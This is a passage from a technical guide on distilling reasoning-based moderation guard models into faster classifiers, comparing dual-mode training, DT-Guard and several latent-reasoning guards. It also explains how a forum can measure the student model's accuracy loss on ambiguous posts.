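Training on reasoning traces could plausibly help a student that gives only a verdict when it runs. A verdict gives the student one bit of information about the go-between post. A trace adds perhaps a hundred words to predict, including something like "the author is finding customers for the seller". To predict those words, the student has to represent the author's role in the sale in its internal state. Verdicts and traces adjust the same weights, so the student may still represent that role when it answers immediately. But it may instead learn to work out the role only while writing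 a trace, in which case the traces don't help it answer directly.

This approach predates its use in guards. According to *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026), Deng and colleagues developed training schedules that replace written reasoning with internal computation in stages, and Hao and colleagues fed a model's internal states back to it in place of words. Most of that work dealt with mathematics and logic.

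### One model with two modes

The simplest method is to train on a mix of examples with and without reasoning. In the NVIDIA study, Sreedhar and colleagues split their training data at random, so that half the examples included DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces and half had only labels. A special token at the start of each example marked which format the model should produce, and the operator uses the same token to choose the format when running the model. When the operator chooses labels only, the model takes no longer than a label-only guard.

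The table gives average F1 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. "Custom policies" combines DynaGuardrail and CoSA, the two tests whose policies were not in the training data.

| Training and mode | Safety benchmarks | DynaGuardrail | CoSA | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 83.2 | 87.1 | 81.8 | 84.5 |
| Traces only, with reasoning | 84.1 | 87.6 | 88.2 | 87.8 |
| Dual-mode, fast | 84.7 | 87.7 | 83.2 | 85.5 |
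| Dual-mode, with reasoning | 84.6 | 87.0 | 86.5 | 86.8 |

These figures allow a calculation of the share of the gap kept, with the guard trained only on traces in the role of the teacher. (The student didn't learn from that guard's verdicts, but both learned from the same traces.)

$$\text{Safety benchmarks: } \frac{84.7-83.2}{84.1-83.2} = \frac{1.5}{0.9} \approx 167\%$$

$$\text{Custom policies: } \frac{85.5-84.5}{87.8-84.5} = \frac{1.0}{3.3} \approx 30\%$$

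The fast mode's share is above 100% on the safety benchmarks because it outscored the reasoning guard overall. It kept all of reasoning's gain on OpenAI's moderation set and 4.6 of the 5.9 points gained on the XSTest responses, and it avoided the reasoning guard's 4-point loss on the Aegis 2.0 responses.

On custom policies most of the benefit disappeared, and nearly all of the loss was on CoSA. The clearest example is CoSA's gaming policy, which allows language that a safety guard would normally flag. The label-only model scored 72.0 on this policy, while the dual-mode model scored 76.5 in fast mode and 86.7 with reasoning switched on. Both modes use the same weights, so the 10-point difference between them comes from writing the reasoning trace.

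This makes sense if training on reasoning traces mostly stores conclusions about familiar kinds of content. A model can learn during training that a question about "killing" a computer process is harmless, but it has to work out how an unfamiliar policy applies to a post from the policy text when classifying the post. Sreedhar and colleagues accordingly suggest using the fast mode for a policy that stays the same and the reasoning mode for a new or changed one.

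The 30% figure is rough. Repeated runs of the reasoning guard had a standard deviation of 0.2 points on the safety benchmarks and 1.3 on custom policies. The published scores average four such runs, which halves the error, but all four used the same trained model, and retraining it would add more variation. If retraining moved the label-only and fast-mode scores by half a point each, as a change of training sample did on the safety benchmarks, the 1.0-point gain would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way. The fast mode could then have closed anywhere from none to about 70% of the gap, and would still be unlikely to have closed all of it.

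The result on the safety benchmarks may depend on model size. When Sreedhar and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the label-only version scored 80.7, the fast mode 81.6 and the reasoning guard 83.0, so the fast mode kept 39% of the reasoning guard's advantage over the label-only version. (On custom policies, the Gemma models were only 0.3 points apart, too little to calculate a share.) A forum that wants a small classifier should probably expect a result closer to Gemma's.

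Even so, the method takes little extra work to try. A reasoning guard already writes traces when it labels the training posts, so the forum only has to store them. The forum should first remove traces that cite rules that aren't in its policy, since OpenAI warns that its guard sometimes invents content.

### DT-Guard: traces for the difficult examples

Ant Group's researchers tried several ways of allocating reasoning traces when they trained *DT-Guard*, which is based on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In use, the guard writes no reasoning, only three short labels in order: the user's intent (normal, risky or attack), the category of risk, and the verdict. This is slightly more than a single-step verdict, because the model can use the intent it has just written when it chooses the verdict.

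Training has three stages, all using the corpus that GLM-5.1 labelled. In the first stage, every Borderline example and a random half of the rest include their traces. The other examples have only the three labels.

The researchers then ran the resulting model three times on each training example and counted how often it reached the correct verdict:

$$s_i = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i^{(k)} = y_i\right]$$

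Here y_i is the label in the corpus and ŷ_i^(k) is the verdict in run k. Examples with a score of 3 need no further work. Examples with a score of 0 go into the next stage, hard-case training, where the model sees them more often and learns from their traces. Ranking the model's own answers to these examples wouldn't help, because none of them was right.

The last stage uses examples with a score of 1 or 2, which have at least one correct and one incorrect output. The researchers paired these outputs, including their traces, for direct preference optimisation, the method GuardReasoner used. Suppose the corpus labels the go-between post unsafe and the model agrees in 60% of runs. The post then has a 0.72 probability of reaching the preference stage, where training pushes the model firmly towards "unsafe". This removes useful doubt if the policy leaves the question open, unless the labelling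 process has already marked the post as Borderline.

The table shows average F1 at each step, always with the reasoning switched off.

| Training | Prompts | Responses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, without intent | 85.5 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| Labels only, with intent | 86.3 | 84.8 | 85.6 |
| Traces on every example | 83.1 | 82.4 | 82.8 |
| Traces on a random half | 84.0 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Traces on all Borderline cases and half of the rest | 85.9 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
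| The same, plus hard-case training | 86.5 | 86.3 | 86.4 |
| The same, plus preference pairs | 88.6 | 87.0 | 87.8 |

The model trained with traces on every example scored 2.8 points lower than the one trained on labels alone. The researchers attribute this to a format mismatch. If every training example has the reasoning before the verdict, the model learns to predict the verdict from the content and the trace together, P(y | x, r). With reasoning switched off, it has to predict the verdict from the content alone, P(y | x), which it was not trained to do. Including examples without traces trains it to do this.

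But the mismatch can't explain everything, because a random half-and-half mixture still scored 1.6 points below labels alone. NVIDIA used the same proportions and gained 1.5 points. NVIDIA's mode token may explain the difference, since it keeps the two formats apart and *DT-Guard* mentions no equivalent. This is only a guess, because the two studies also used different models, labels and traces.

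The gain from giving traces to every Borderline example is also hard to interpret. About half of these examples already had traces in the random mixture, so the new mixture added traces to only some 22,000 of the 812,000 examples, or fewer than 3%. The average rose by 2 points, but scores on some individual tests changed much more. F1 rose from 86.6 to 99.8 on the HarmBench prompts and fell from 90.2 to 84.2 on another test, S-Eval. It seems unlikely that so small a change in the data caused all of these differences. Variation between training runs may account for much of them, and *DT-Guard* reports only one figure per variant. The 0.4-point lead over labels alone is too small to count as evidence that the traces helped.

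The final model leads the label-only version by a more convincing 2.2 points, but 1.8 of these come from the two later stages. Both stages use traces, and they also give the model extra training on the examples that are hardest for it. The researchers could have given a label-only student similar training by running it three times on each example, repeating the ones it always got wrong, and building preference pairs from its correct and incorrect labels. They didn't test this, so the final gain can't be credited to reasoning alone. The share of the gap kept can't be calculated either, because *DT-Guard* gives no score for the same model with its reasoning switched on.

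DT-Guard's lead over other guards is also weak evidence that reasoning helps. The final version scored 87.8, compared with 85.8 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. But the label-only version with intent labels had already scored 85.6 with half as many parameters as Qwen3Guard, so much of DT-Guard's performance probably comes from the corpus.

### Hidden states in place of sentences

The methods described so far remove the reasoning step at run time. Latent reasoning keeps some extra computation without writing out the reasoning in words. When a language model writes, each pass ends in a hidden state, a long list of numbers from which the model chooses the next word. The next pass starts from that word, so any other information in the hidden state can reach it only indirectly. In latent reasoning, the model skips the word and feeds the hidden state directly into the next pass.

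Sai and colleagues used this for CoLaGuard, which they trained in stages on the GuardReasoner corpus. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write its reasoning and then its labels. Next, they replaced the first reasoning step in each trace with a latent step. In later stages they replaced the first two steps, then the first three, and so on up to six, because about 80% of the traces have no more than six steps. In the last stage they deleted the remaining reasoning text from the longer traces.

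For the go-between post, the first sentence of the trace might be that the author has nothing to sell. After a latent step replaces that sentence, the model still has to write the next one, about introductions helping a sale along. The training loss covers only the remaining sentences and the labels. The latent step has no target of its own, so training changes it only in ways that help the model predict what follows.

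A pretrained model expects words as input, and raw hidden states can confuse it. CoLaGuard therefore blends two ingredients:

$$\tilde{e}_t = \alpha\, h_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\, e_{\text{pred}}$$

Here h_{t−1} is the previous hidden state, and e_pred is a probability-weighted average of the representations of the likely next words. Training starts with α at 1, which is pure hidden-state feedback, and lowers it to 0.6. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a small trained network then adjusts the blend before the next pass. A version with pure hidden-state feedback throughout scored 81.8, two points below the full method.

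CoLaGuard reached a macro-F1 (here, the plain average over the benchmarks) of 83.78, and GuardReasoner reached 83.77. CoLaGuard was 12.9 times faster, taking 342 milliseconds per query instead of 4,408. Llama Guard 3, which doesn't reason, took 111 milliseconds and scored 75.6, but this comparison exaggerates the value of reasoning because Llama Guard 3 had different training data. Sai and colleagues didn't train a label-only model on the GuardReasoner corpus. Na trained one using a smaller Llama and found that it matched the version with written reasoning, so a label-only student might also have matched CoLaGuard.

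Sai and colleagues tested whether the latent steps matter by running the trained model with fewer of them. Macro-F1 was 80.9 with no latent steps, 82.3 with two, 82.4 with four and 83.8 with six. The steps clearly affect the verdict, but the model had learned to answer after six, so stopping it early creates another format mismatch. The 2.9-point drop from six steps to none therefore probably overstates what the steps add.

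A latent-reasoning guard falls between a reasoning guard and a direct-label classifier because it can build one conclusion on another without writing out its reasoning. A direct-label classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B must reach its verdict within the model's 32 layers. CoLaGuard feeds the final layer's output back into the first layer six times, so information can pass through about 7 × 32 = 224 layers before the verdict. In principle, that leaves room for the two steps that the go-between post requires. This takes six extra passes, compared with several hundred for written reasoning. However, the operator can't read the hidden states to find out why a post was removed.

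### Fewer steps, and an explanation on demand

Two later systems try to restore the explanation without slowing the verdict. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) started from the finished GuardReasoner models and replaced their written reasoning with latent steps, one task at a time. It first replaced the reasoning about the user's request, then about whether the chatbot refused, and then about the chatbot's response.

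REALGuard also varies the number of latent steps it uses. After each step, it calculates the probability that the reasoning is over, and it writes its labels once that probability exceeds 0.7 or it has taken six steps. The 8-billion-parameter version used 1.6 steps on average, and the 3-billion-parameter version used 3.3.

The 8-billion-parameter model took 57 milliseconds to give a verdict, compared with 792 for GuardReasoner in the same test, and average F1 over the three tasks rose from 84.0 to 84.9. CoLaGuard took 59 milliseconds in this test, so using fewer latent steps saved hardly any time. Both guards still write 13 to 15 tokens of formatted labels, one pass per token, which now takes longer than the reasoning. Shortening the output would therefore save more time than cutting more latent steps.

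REALGuard's researchers also ran the control that is missing from the CoLaGuard study. They started from the same GuardReasoner models and, with the same settings, trained them further on labels alone:

| Parameters | GuardReasoner, as released | Further training, labels only | REALGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 81.7 | 81.5 | 82.7 |
| 3 billion | 82.5 | 83.0 | 84.4 |
| 8 billion | 84.0 | 83.0 | 85.0 |

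REALGuard leads the label-only models by 1.2, 1.4 and 2.1 points. The label-only results are from single runs, but the three REALGuard runs at each size had a standard deviation of no more than 0.2, so the differences are probably real. The lead is less relevant to a forum than it looks because much of it comes from detecting whether a chatbot refused a request. Without that task, it shrinks to about 0.5, 0.7 and 1.7 points. At 8 billion parameters, label-only training also left the model a point worse than it was at the start, which suggests that these settings didn't suit it. Because the label-only models began as reasoning guards, the comparison measures the value of latent steps at run time rather than what a student gains from seeing traces.

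Average scores also hide losses on disguised requests. On a set of about 3,100 adversarial examples, mostly attempts to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, the 8-billion-parameter versions of GuardReasoner, REALGuard and CoLaGuard had F1 scores of 93.6, 92.6 and 88.2. With 1 billion parameters, REALGuard scored 89.2 to GuardReasoner's 92.0, though with 3 billion there was no loss. Part of CoLaGuard's deficit may come from its training, which had no preference stage. Even so, a guard that equals its teacher on the standard benchmarks can be noticeably worse when someone tries to fool it, as cheat sellers will.

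REALGuard has a separate 1-billion-parameter decoder that writes a short justification from the conversation and the guard's latent states. This takes about 245 milliseconds for the largest guard, and the operator runs it only when somebody asks for an explanation. A language model judged 88% of the explanations acceptable, and it agreed with human reviewers on about 95% of a sample of 386.

These explanations are mostly a fresh reading of the conversation, written after the verdict, so they may not show why the guard reached it. A decoder given only the conversation produced acceptable explanations 84% of the time, while one given only the guard's latent states did so 59% of the time. The explanations can also defend a wrong verdict fluently. In one example, a user asks whether digoxin, a heart drug, is fatal, and the chatbot answers that it isn't, although an overdose can kill. The guard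 passed the answer, and the decoder explained that it "provides factual information without any negative implications".

Islam and colleagues avoid step-by-step computation altogether. Their system, LR-Guard, adds 32 learned tokens to the end of the input. Eight of them stand for the strongest innocent reading of the content, eight for the strongest harmful reading, and sixteen for weighing the two. For the go-between post, the innocent reading might be a member recommending software, and the harmful one a broker recruiting buyers. LR-Guard's teacher writes all of this out as text. During training, the student's hidden states at each group of tokens have to resemble the teacher's hidden states over the corresponding text:

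$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \sum_{i} \left[\,1 - \cos(h_i, z_i)\,\right]$$

The sum runs over the three parts of the reasoning, where h_i summarises the teacher's states for part i and z_i summarises the student's. The 32 tokens are part of the input, so the model processes them together in one pass. They give the model more positions to compute over, but the information still passes through the layers only once before the model starts to write. In this respect, LR-Guard is closer to a direct-label classifier than CoLaGuard is.

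LR-Guard took 505 milliseconds to answer a single request, compared with 9,821 for the teacher, which made it 19.4 times faster. That includes the time it needed to write a formatted answer quoting the offending words. When it gave only its verdict, it took 70 milliseconds, or 25 per request in batches of fifty. Its F1 was higher than the teacher's in six of nine combinations of training and test data. But the teacher was sometimes only slightly better than a guard trained without reasoning. On WildGuardMix, the teacher scored 89.1, while LR-Guard and WildGuard, an older guard trained on the same dataset without reasoning, both scored 88.9.

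Islam and colleagues tested whether the learned tokens affect the verdict by replacing the tokens' hidden states with those from another example. The model's confidence in the correct answer rose on average when the other example had the same label, and generally fell when it had the opposite label.

LR-Guard can also reconstruct the teacher's reasoning as text, which brings the total time for a single request to 2.8 seconds. One annotator compared 100 reconstructions with the originals and found that 72 preserved all three parts. In 15 cases the reconstructed reasoning didn't agree with LR-Guard's verdict, so a moderator couldn't use it to explain a ban.

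### Latent steps on custom policies

CoLaGuard, REALGuard and LR-Guard learned fixed sets of harm categories. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) applied latent reasoning to policies that the guard receives together with the content, the setting in which NVIDIA's fast mode lost most of the benefit. Its 4-billion-parameter guard uses four latent steps to analyse the user's intent and six to analyse the policy, then outputs the rules that the content breaks.

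The researchers tested it on a modified version of DynaBench, where each example comes with an average of about 14 rules. They shuffled the rules and, in some examples, removed the rule that the content broke, which made the correct answer "safe". Accuracy was 68.1% with no latent steps, 72.2% with ten and 73.1% with written reasoning. Ten latent steps achieved about 80% of the accuracy gain from written reasoning, at nearly five times the speed.

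That is much better than the 30% for NVIDIA's fast mode, and it fits the idea that an unfamiliar policy requires computation at run time. But the two figures come from different models and tests. LPG also trained on other examples from DynaBench, while the NVIDIA guards had no training on the custom policies in their test, so familiarity with that kind of rule may explain some of LPG's success. The ten steps also take time. A verdict took 871 milliseconds on this test, far too long for a forum that needs one in 20.

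### Which method suits which constraint

All of these methods as published need a decoder, because the student must either write reasoning during training or start from a model that did. A forum that has chosen an encoder or a small network on frozen embeddings should train it on labels and focus on the quality of those labels.

If the forum can run a decoder and its policy rarely changes, dual-mode training is the best starting point. It doesn't slow responses, the traces already exist, and the reasoning mode remains available. The forum should train a label-only version too and compare them on its own test posts, since the published gains are small and didn't appear in every study. DT-Guard's later stages are worth adding if the student still makes many mistakes on difficult posts, but they require running the student three times over the training data, and a label-only student may benefit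 from them just as much.

Latent reasoning makes more sense for an operator that supplies the policy with each request, can wait a few hundred milliseconds, and can't generate written reasoning for every message. It also requires the most engineering, because training takes several stages and the serving software has to accept hidden states as input, or extra learned tokens for LR-Guard.

The need for explanations is a weaker reason to choose it. Members will appeal only a small share of removals, and the forum can send those posts back to the original reasoning guard. This takes longer than running REALGuard's decoder, but it provides reasons along with a second verdict, which may correct the first.

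## Measuring how much accuracy survives on ambiguous cases

The forum now has a teacher and at least one trained student, and it needs to measure how much less accurate the student is than the teacher on ambiguous posts like the go-between's. Benchmark averages don't measure this, because the benchmarks use other policies and contain few such posts. The forum needs its own test, and before scoring anything it has to decide which ambiguous posts have a right answer for a student to learn.

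### When a correct label exists

The go-between post is ambiguous because the policy doesn't settle how to label it, so it has no correct label until the policy's owner decides. A student trained before that decision can only learn how the teacher tends to label such posts, but once the owner decides, it can learn the correct label like any other.

Gaps like this are common in real instructions. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* analyses DICES, a public dataset in which 123 people rated each of 350 chatbot conversations. Some raters marked a reply unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of rejecting a harmful remark, and others because it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. Experts had labelled these replies safe, but the policy didn't specify how to label either kind of reply.

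Other posts are ambiguous because the verdict depends on intent or context. The reply "still available, same price" is harmless in a thread about a used keyboard but advertises a cheat in a thread about an aimbot. If 70% of such replies belong to cheat sales, no model that sees only the reply can be right about them more than 70% of the time, however long it reasons. The student can learn the correct label only if the forum also gives it the thread. When the verdict depends on what the author privately meant, even the moderators can't check the label, so the policy has to specify what counts as evidence of intent.

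Sometimes judges have all the facts, read the policy the same way and still disagree, because they have different standards for words like "demeaning". The student can then learn what share of moderators would remove a post, or what the head moderator would do, but no label is correct independent of whose standard is used. In one DICES conversation, a user argues that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot talks kindly about nature before asking whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters judged this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

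Each person's standards for harm are partly stable from one judgement to the next. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 mostly borderline prompts. GPT-4.1 predicted a person's other ratings with an average error of 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1 when given 100 of that person's ratings, and 0.254 when given the group's average ratings instead. A person's own ratings would not have helped if the disagreement came only from carelessness.

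The three sources overlap in practice, since closing a gap in a policy often means adopting one side's values. Mistakes also look like disagreement. For example, some DICES raters judged the user's messages instead of the chatbot's reply. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examines 91 conversations in which most human raters disagreed with most models about intent, and identifies two systematic kinds of human error. Those conversations do have a correct label, but a majority vote among people can miss it.

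### What the average hides

Suppose 6% of the forum's posts are ambiguous and the moderators have settled the correct label for each. The forum tests three models on 10,000 posts. The baseline learned from old moderation decisions instead of the teacher's verdicts. The table gives percent accuracy.

| Model | Clear posts (9,400) | Ambiguous posts (600) | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 95.0 | 80.0 | 94.1 |
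| Student | 94.5 | 68.0 | 92.9 |
| Baseline | 94.0 | 65.0 | 92.3 |
| Share of the gap kept | 50% | 20% | 35% |

If a is the share of ambiguous posts, the overall loss is

$$(1-a)\,\Delta_{\text{clear}} + a\,\Delta_{\text{ambiguous}} = 0.94 \times 0.5 + 0.06 \times 12 \approx 1.2 \text{ points}$$

The student makes 72 more mistakes than the teacher on the 600 ambiguous posts and only 47 more on the 9,400 clear ones. The overall loss of 1.2 points, which looks acceptable for a much faster verdict, hides this difference. On the ambiguous posts, where the teacher was most useful, the student has kept 20% of the teacher's advantage. The overall figure of 35% doesn't describe either group, and it would change if the forum put a different proportion of ambiguous posts in the test.

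The forum should also check whether the 72 extra mistakes are misses or false alarms. If all of them are missed go-betweens, cheat sellers will find the gap quickly. A mixture of both is harder to exploit.

### Finding the ambiguous posts

Posts on which the teacher's verdicts differ across repeated runs are the easiest ambiguous posts to collect, but they make a poor test set. If the teacher calls a post a violation in 60% of runs, a single run is right at most 60% of the time. Selecting such posts therefore guarantees that the teacher looks weak, and a student that learned the majority verdict can easily match it. The set also excludes posts that divide the moderators but that the teacher gets right every time, which are the posts where the student's accuracy can fall furthest below the teacher's.

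Another problem is that a model's split votes are only weakly related to human disagreement. *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) compared the two on 1,000 items from a hate-speech dataset that keeps every annotator's rating. Inconsistency across ten runs of GPT-5.4-Nano correlated with disagreement among people at 0.31, accounting for about a tenth of the variation. The correlation rose to 0.41 with a method that prompts the model to judge from five perspectives, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, and compares its justifications as well as its verdicts. When the five prompts were identical, the method lost its advantage over a simpler measure.

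Using several models doesn't solve the problem either. *Improving Labeling Consistency* compares how three human raters and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) labeled the intent behind 392 conversations. For harassment, the raters disagreed among themselves on about 4% of conversations, as did the models. For non-violent crime, the raters disagreed on 30% and the models on 8%. Even if the raters also disagreed on every conversation that split the models, model disagreement would have identified only 28% of those that split the raters.

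It is better to start by having three or more moderators judge a random sample of posts independently, without seeing the teacher's verdict, and write a line explaining each decision. The explanations are important because verdicts alone don't show why moderators disagree. For example, Wawer and Chudziak describe a comment claiming that some unnamed people have lost touch with reality. Annotators may have disagreed about it because they valued political speech differently, or because nobody could tell who "these people" were.

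The forum keeps the posts that its moderators disagreed on. It can also add posts that the teacher labeled differently across runs, as long as it records each post's source and scores the two groups separately. Experts who took no part in the first round then read each post with its thread and the policy, and choose "violation", "no violation" or "the policy doesn't decide this". Posts given the third label go to the policy's owner and stay out of the accuracy figures until the owner rules on them.

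Even careful labelling leaves some doubt. *BingoGuard* (2025) describes a test set of 988 chatbot responses graded by severity. Annotators with written guidelines reached a Fleiss kappa of 0.53, meaning their agreement was 53% of the way from chance to perfect. The researchers consider this comparable to published agreement on simpler safe/unsafe labels.

### Scoring posts without a single right answer

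When moderators disagree because of their values, the forum can compare the student's score with the share of moderators who would remove the post. Ni and colleagues use the average distance between the two:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |p_i - \hat{p}_i|$$

Here p_i is the share of people who give item i a positive label, and p̂_i is the model's prediction. They also calculate the correlation between p̂(1 − p̂) and p(1 − p) to see whether the model is uncertain about the same items as people are. Neither measure is enough alone. If a student outputs 0.2 for a post that 80% of moderators would remove, its uncertainty matches theirs but its answer is wrong, and only the distance between p̂ and p shows the error.

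Converting annotator shares back into yes/no labels can distort the result. *Bielik Guard* (2026) trains a fast Polish classifier on the percentage of annotators who put each text in a category. For the F1 score, a text counts as positive if at least 60% of annotators chose the category, but a prediction counts as positive at 0.5 or above. A classifier that reproduced the human percentages perfectly would therefore be marked wrong on every text where at least 50% but less than 60% of annotators chose the category.

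*AcuityBench* (2026) offers another test. It measures how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, including 217 ambiguous ones. It replaces one physician at a time on a panel with the model and checks whether the panel's consensus changes. A forum could do the same with five moderators. If swapping in the student changes the panel's decision about as often as swapping in another moderator, the student's judgement is within the normal human range.

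### Agreement with the teacher is not correctness

For ambiguous posts that do have a correct label, the forum should count four outcomes. The 600 ambiguous posts in the example might divide like this:

| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher right | 390 | 90 |
| Teacher wrong | 18 | 102 |

The student agrees with the teacher on 492 posts (82%) and is correct on 408 (68%). Distillation lost the 90 posts that only the teacher gets right, and better training of the student might recover some of them. Fixing the 102 that both get wrong requires a clearer policy or a better teacher.

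The student's accuracy can't fall below the teacher's by more than the share of posts on which their verdicts differ. If they agree on 97% of ambiguous posts, the student has lost at most 3 percentage points, and the forum knows this without any expert labels. At 82% agreement, the loss could be up to 18 points, so the forum needs expert labels to measure it.

### How many ambiguous posts the test needs

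The teacher and student should judge the same posts. Wherever they give the same verdict they are both right or both wrong, so only the posts on which they differ affect the gap in accuracy. If d is the share of such posts and δ is the drop that the forum wants to detect, it needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}$$

ambiguous posts. This gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. (The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution.) For a drop of five points, δ is 0.05:

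| Verdicts that differ | Ambiguous posts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 310 |
| 15% | 470 |
| 25% | 790 |

If the teacher's accuracy were 80% and the student's 75%, detecting the difference by testing them on separate sets of posts would take about 1,100 posts for each. Detecting the 12-point drop in the earlier example takes only about 100 posts.

If 6% of posts are ambiguous, the forum would have to screen about 7,800 random posts to find 470. It can save some of this work by searching for known types of ambiguous posts, such as those from go-betweens, but the result then applies only to those types.

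To measure the drop, experts only need to label the posts where the teacher and student disagree. If the verdicts differ on 15%, that is about 70 of the 470 posts. Suppose the teacher is right on 47 of these and the student on 23. The drop is then 24 out of 470, or about 5 points. The experts must not know which model gave which verdict. They should also label a random sample of the other 400 posts so the forum can estimate how often both models are wrong.

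Expert mistakes make the drop harder to detect. If experts mislabel 10% of posts at random, a true drop of 5 points appears as 4 on average, and the forum needs about 740 posts instead of 470 to detect it. The calculation also leaves out variation between training runs, so the forum should train about three students before deciding that one method beats another.

### What published evaluations measure

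Several of the guards described earlier rely on ambiguous examples in training, but their papers don't report separate scores for them. *DT-Guard* reports F1 on 17 benchmarks but gives no separate result for Borderline items. Sreedhar and colleagues trained their reasoning guard again on the examples it got right in only two or three of four runs, which raised its average F1 on the safety benchmarks from 84.1 to 84.8. They didn't compare the guard with a fast student on such examples, and they defined difficulty by whether the guard's own runs disagreed.

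When the policy is left unspecified, a guard's score can depend heavily on how strict it is. Switching the released 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard from strict to loose mode raises its F1 on OpenAI's moderation set from 68.8 to 81.3, but the guard scores higher on Aegis in strict mode. A guard can't work out which policy to follow by reasoning more about the content.

The choice had much less effect on chatbot responses, where it moved F1 by less than 2 points on six of seven test sets. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* suggests that prompts are affected more because some datasets allow a borderline prompt, since the chatbot may still answer safely, while others block it. If a forum compares guards on someone else's borderline data, a gap of ten points may therefore reflect differences in strictness rather than accuracy. These benchmarks also label everything safe or unsafe, so the scores don't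 show whether people disagree about the content in the Controversial class.

Li and colleagues used the *PluriHarms* ratings to test a direct guard and a reasoning guard. WildGuard, with 7 billion parameters, classifies a prompt directly, while SafetyAnalyst, with 8 billion, first works through the possible harms and benefits. On the 50 test prompts, the average error was 0.364 for WildGuard's probabilities and 0.361 for SafetyAnalyst, barely better than the 0.386 for random guessing. GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.263 without any examples.

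This comparison suggests that written reasoning doesn't bring a guard much closer to human opinion if the guard has learned the wrong standard. It doesn't test distillation, though, because the two guards had different training, only SafetyAnalyst was fitted to the average human ratings, and the raters applied their own values instead of a policy. The form of the output mattered more than the reasoning. WildGuard's yes/no verdicts had an error of 0.403, worse than guessing, so a forum that reduces its student model's score to a verdict discards useful information about borderline posts.

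A direct classifier can learn to predict human disagreement if its training data records that disagreement. Ni and colleagues trained two encoders on the share of people who chose each label. One was ModernBERT-large, the encoder that Na used for LeanGuard. On items that strongly divided people, its predictions were closer on average to the human shares than the best language model's in four of five datasets. The exception was hate speech, the dataset closest to moderation, where the average distance was 0.246 for ModernBERT and 0.170 for the best language model. On randomly chosen hate-speech posts, the other encoder, DeBERTa-V3, identified the posts that divided people better than any language model did.

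Those encoders needed thousands of examples with several human ratings each, which most platforms don't have. The language models didn't need any such examples. The DeepSeek-R1 models predicted human splits poorly, and forcing them to reason for longer didn't reliably help. But asking conventional models to reason before answering improved their predictions on the divisive items in 70% of 50 comparisons. So reasoning itself may be harmless here, and the problem may come from training on questions that have one right answer.

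Reasoning helps most clearly on cases that are hard but have a definite label. But the results from Capital One's guard and NVIDIA's dual-mode guard each compare the same model with and without written reasoning, so they don't show how well a separately trained student would do on the same cases. REALGuard's adversarial test comes closer to showing this, though a disguised request is often clear once a reader sees through the disguise, so the test may not measure accuracy on ambiguous cases.

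### Rules that one pass cannot apply

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a direct-label classifier to lose accuracy on some posts, however good its labels are. Each step that depends on an earlier conclusion must be computed in a later layer, and the classifier makes only one pass through its L layers. A reasoning guard with the same number of layers that writes T tokens of reasoning can carry out a chain of computation up to about T × L layers long.

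Complexity theory makes the limit more precise. All these language models and encoders are transformers, and a transformer with fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. This class contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve when their gates can count inputs. Under a standard conjecture, it excludes some step-by-step problems, such as working out who holds what after a long series of swaps.

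This limit applies to inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't prove that a 32-layer model must fail on any particular 200-word post. The practical question is which moderation rules require long chains of dependent steps.

Exceptions to exceptions usually don't. Suppose the forum bans selling cheats (S), allows it in a section for testers (T), bans it there too if the cheat works in ranked matches (R), and lifts that last ban if the game's developer has approved the cheat (A). The rule seems to require four decisions in sequence. But if each letter is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, a post breaks the rule exactly when

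$$8S - 4T + 2R - A > 5.5$$

An ordinary sale scores 8 and is a violation. A sale in the testers' section scores 4 and is allowed. If the cheat works in ranked matches, that score rises to 6, and approval lowers it to 5. Once the classifier represents the four facts, its last layer can apply the whole rule in one step. The nested exceptions are part of a fixed policy, so training can store them in the weights.

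Rare combinations are a more likely cause of errors. If only two of the forum's 20,000 training posts involve an approved ranked-match cheat in the testers' section, the student will probably not learn the last exception. The forum can fix this by writing more posts like those two.

A model can also count in one pass. To apply a rule against advertising the same product three times, it has to compare messages and add up the matches, and both operations can happen in parallel. BARRED's label-only students did well on a similar rule, though the count was always small.

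How hard cross-references are to handle depends on whether the model sees the policy during training or only at run time. If rule 7 refers to a definition of "trader" and that definition refers to a list of exempt accounts, a student trained on this one policy can learn the combined result. A model that receives the policy at run time has to follow the references in order, because each lookup depends on the one before. This may be why extra reasoning effort helped GPT-5.5 mainly on the policies with invented terms, which the model had to look up. A large classifier may still have enough layers to follow a short chain of references, so part of the difficulty is learning to follow it.

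A post can require serial reasoning even under a simple rule. Suppose banned members may not post through other people's accounts, and a thread records twenty account trades among six members. To find out who controls each account at the end, a reader has to apply the trades in order. A reasoning guard can write down the owners after every trade, while a direct-label classifier has to track all the trades within its layers. Posts like this are probably rare on most forums. The go-between post needs only a couple of conclusions, so its main difficulty is the gap in the policy.

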